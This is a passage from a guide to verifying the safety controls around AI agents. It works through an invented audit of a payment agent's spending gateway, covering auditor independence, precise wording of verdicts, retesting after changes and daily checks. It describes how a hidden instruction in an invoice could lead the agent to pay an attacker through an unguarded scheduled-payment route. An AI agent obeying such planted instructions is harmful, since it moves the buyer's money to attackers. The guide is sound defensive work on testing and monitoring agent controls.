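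In October 2026 the AICPA, the accountants' body behind SOC 2, opened a consultation on proposed changes to the SOC 2 criteria (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*). That month it also announced a certification for AI systems and agents with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). A buyer offered a SOC 2 report or this certification should ask whether the assessor tried to make a forbidden payment.

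An honest assessor may still soften a conclusion to keep a client. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that insurers, regulators, industry levies or business customers could pay for audits instead. It favors looking closely at insurers and regulators as payers, because insurers lose money if they misjudge a risk. Two of its many authors work for the AI Underwriting Company, which may have an interest in that arrangement. The paper says there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work, and it doesn't recommend one.

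A buyer can ask what share of the assessor's income comes from the vendor. Some other professions consider a firm's independence threatened when one client provides 10% or 15% of its annual fees. The buyer should also ask for the assessor's first draft of the findings. Companies can often fix problems before publication, so a clean final report may leave out faults that affected earlier payments.

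### The verdict on the payment agent

The table below completes the payment example, and all its figures are invented. The tester worked from November 9 to 13, 2026, on gateway 4.2, using a test account with the buyer's plan and settings.

| Statement | Tests and results | Remaining doubt | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Limit:** the gateway blocks any immediate payment that takes an unapproved account above $10,000 in 30 days | 400 forbidden requests through the web app and API; the bank received none. All 40 permitted payments arrived | Other plans may have different settings | Confirmed |
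| **Component:** a fixed rule decides, without a trained model | A consultant read the gateway's 1,800 lines of code, rebuilt it and matched the measurement. In a copy with the rule off, 20 of 20 forbidden payments went through | Nobody reviewed the enclave's operating system, and an attack on the hardware could forge the attestation | Confirmed |
| **Data:** the rule reads the real account number and a list that the agent cannot edit | 50 of 50 forbidden requests with a false "approved" label failed. None of the agent's 14 tools could edit the list | Someone could trick a finance administrator into approving an account | Confirmed |
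| **Adversary:** the limit on immediate payments holds whatever the model outputs | A script replaced the model in the tests above. Outside testers found no bypass in 15 working days in September | Two minor flaws remain open, and a more skilled attacker might succeed | Supported |
| **Routes:** every payment passes through the gateway | The bank listed two credentials. A nightly job used the older one to send 3 of 3 scheduled payments of $12,000 | There may be more unguarded routes | Contradicted |
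| **Outage:** no payment leaves if the gateway, the approved list or the bank's records are unavailable | The tester disconnected each in turn; 30 of 30 permitted payments failed | Slow or partial failures may behave differently | Confirmed |
| **Lost reply:** the agent does not pay twice if the bank's reply is lost | None, because the bank's test system cannot simulate this | The agent might pay an invoice twice | Untested |
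| **Changes:** only two finance administrators can edit the approved list | The vendor's log shows 11 edits, all by these two people | The vendor controls the log | Supported |

The 400 blocked requests alone would show only that the failure rate for similar requests is below about 0.75%. The limit is rated "confirmed" because the consultant also read the rule and matched the code to the running gateway.

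The vendor had written the nightly job before it built the gateway, and never canceled the job's bank credential. The September testers missed the job because their scope covered only immediate payments. The agent has a tool for scheduling payments, so a hidden instruction in an invoice could get it to pay an attacker $12,000 through the nightly job. The vendor's original statement, that the limit holds whatever the model outputs, is therefore false too. The tester could mark the adversary statement "supported" only after narrowing it to immediate payments.

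A verdict that the buyer could rely on might read:

> The tester checked gateway 4.2 with the buyer's settings on November 9–13, 2026. A fixed rule outside the model blocked every immediate payment above the limit that the tester tried through the web app and API. Scheduled payments bypassed the rule, so the vendor's claim that the agent cannot exceed the limit is false. The buyer should cancel the second bank credential before using the agent, and should watch for duplicate payments, which the tester could not test.

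### Wording that does not overstate the result

An accurate test can still lead to an exaggerated claim if someone reports the result without its conditions. The sample AAL-1 conclusion in *Frontier AI Auditing* avoids this by stating the length of the evaluation and the auditors' access before the finding. It begins "Within our three-week evaluation using API access, we found no evidence".

| Overstated | What the evidence supports |
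|---|---|
| "The limit cannot be bypassed" | "The limit held on the web app and API in gateway 4.2" |
| "The product has no vulnerabilities" | "Testers with source code found no bypass for immediate payments in 15 working days" |
| "The agent is certified" | "A laboratory evaluated version 4.2 of the gateway at EAL4, without the payment service" |

The vendor may want to quote only the first sentence of the verdict in its advertising, so the testing contract should require the vendor to quote all three sentences, with the date.

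### When a verdict expires

Common Criteria distinguishes a product's assurance at the end of an evaluation from maintaining that assurance while it is in use. For cloud products, this distinction can matter within days, as it did when AWS rolled back its first AgentCore fix. Criticism can also go out of date. Unit 42 published its account of the open sandbox on April 7, 2026, eight days before AWS closed the channel.

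An annual review is therefore too slow on its own. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers* tells companies to review their audit policies at least once a year or after significant changes. For an AI product, the reviews after significant changes matter more, and the buyer and vendor should agree in advance on what counts as significant.

| Change | What to repeat |
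|---|---|
| New gateway release | Review the changed code, match the new measurement and rerun every scripted test |
| New model or system prompt | Retest any limits that depend on the model, and check that its tool calls still fill in the same fields |
| New tool, connection or bank credential | Update the list of routes and try a forbidden payment on the new one |
| Changed settings, plan or cloud region | Export the settings again and repeat the limit and outage tests |
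| Repaired flaw, or a repair that the vendor withdraws | Repeat the original attack, with variations |
| Newly published flaw in a component or processor | Review every statement that relies on it |

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that certificates lapse automatically after a material change, but notes that experts haven't agreed on which changes are material for frontier AI. Material changes are easier to define for a payment gateway. When the tester reaches a verdict, the buyer can record the measurement, the hash of the settings, the list of tools and the list of bank credentials. If any of these changes, software can mark the affected statements "untested" until someone repeats the tests.

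### Checks that run every day

Some retesting is cheap enough to automate. Gebala's test of AgentCore's three network modes took six hours and cost $0.08 in cloud fees, and a script could repeat much of it.

The purchasing agent's morning script, which requests one forbidden payment and one for $1, should cover every known route, including the scheduler. On the live account, both payments should go to accounts the buyer owns, so the buyer loses no money if the limit fails.

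A daily check would catch a complete failure after half a day on average, compared with about 45 days for a quarterly test. Partial failures take longer to find. If one misconfigured server handles 20% of requests, a buyer who sends one forbidden request a day has an 89% chance of reaching that server within ten days. The buyer should also vary the time of day, because *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that a company may route requests differently at different hours or for different users.

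These test payments cover only the routes the buyer knows about. Gebala found that AWS's API for listing code interpreters omitted one that AWS supplies by default. A script that checked every listed interpreter would have reported no problems even if a customer's agents were using the unlisted one. The buyer should therefore keep comparing the bank statement with the gateway's signed decisions every day, and ask the bank for its list of credentials every week. The daily comparison covers real payments, so it also helps if the vendor treats test payments differently.

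Outage tests can run every quarter, since they interrupt payments. A new penetration test could follow once a year or after a major redesign.

The buyer should decide beforehand what happens when a check fails. If a forbidden payment goes through, software can suspend the agent's bank access immediately and alert a finance administrator. It should also send an alert when a daily result is missing, because otherwise nobody may notice that the check has stopped running.
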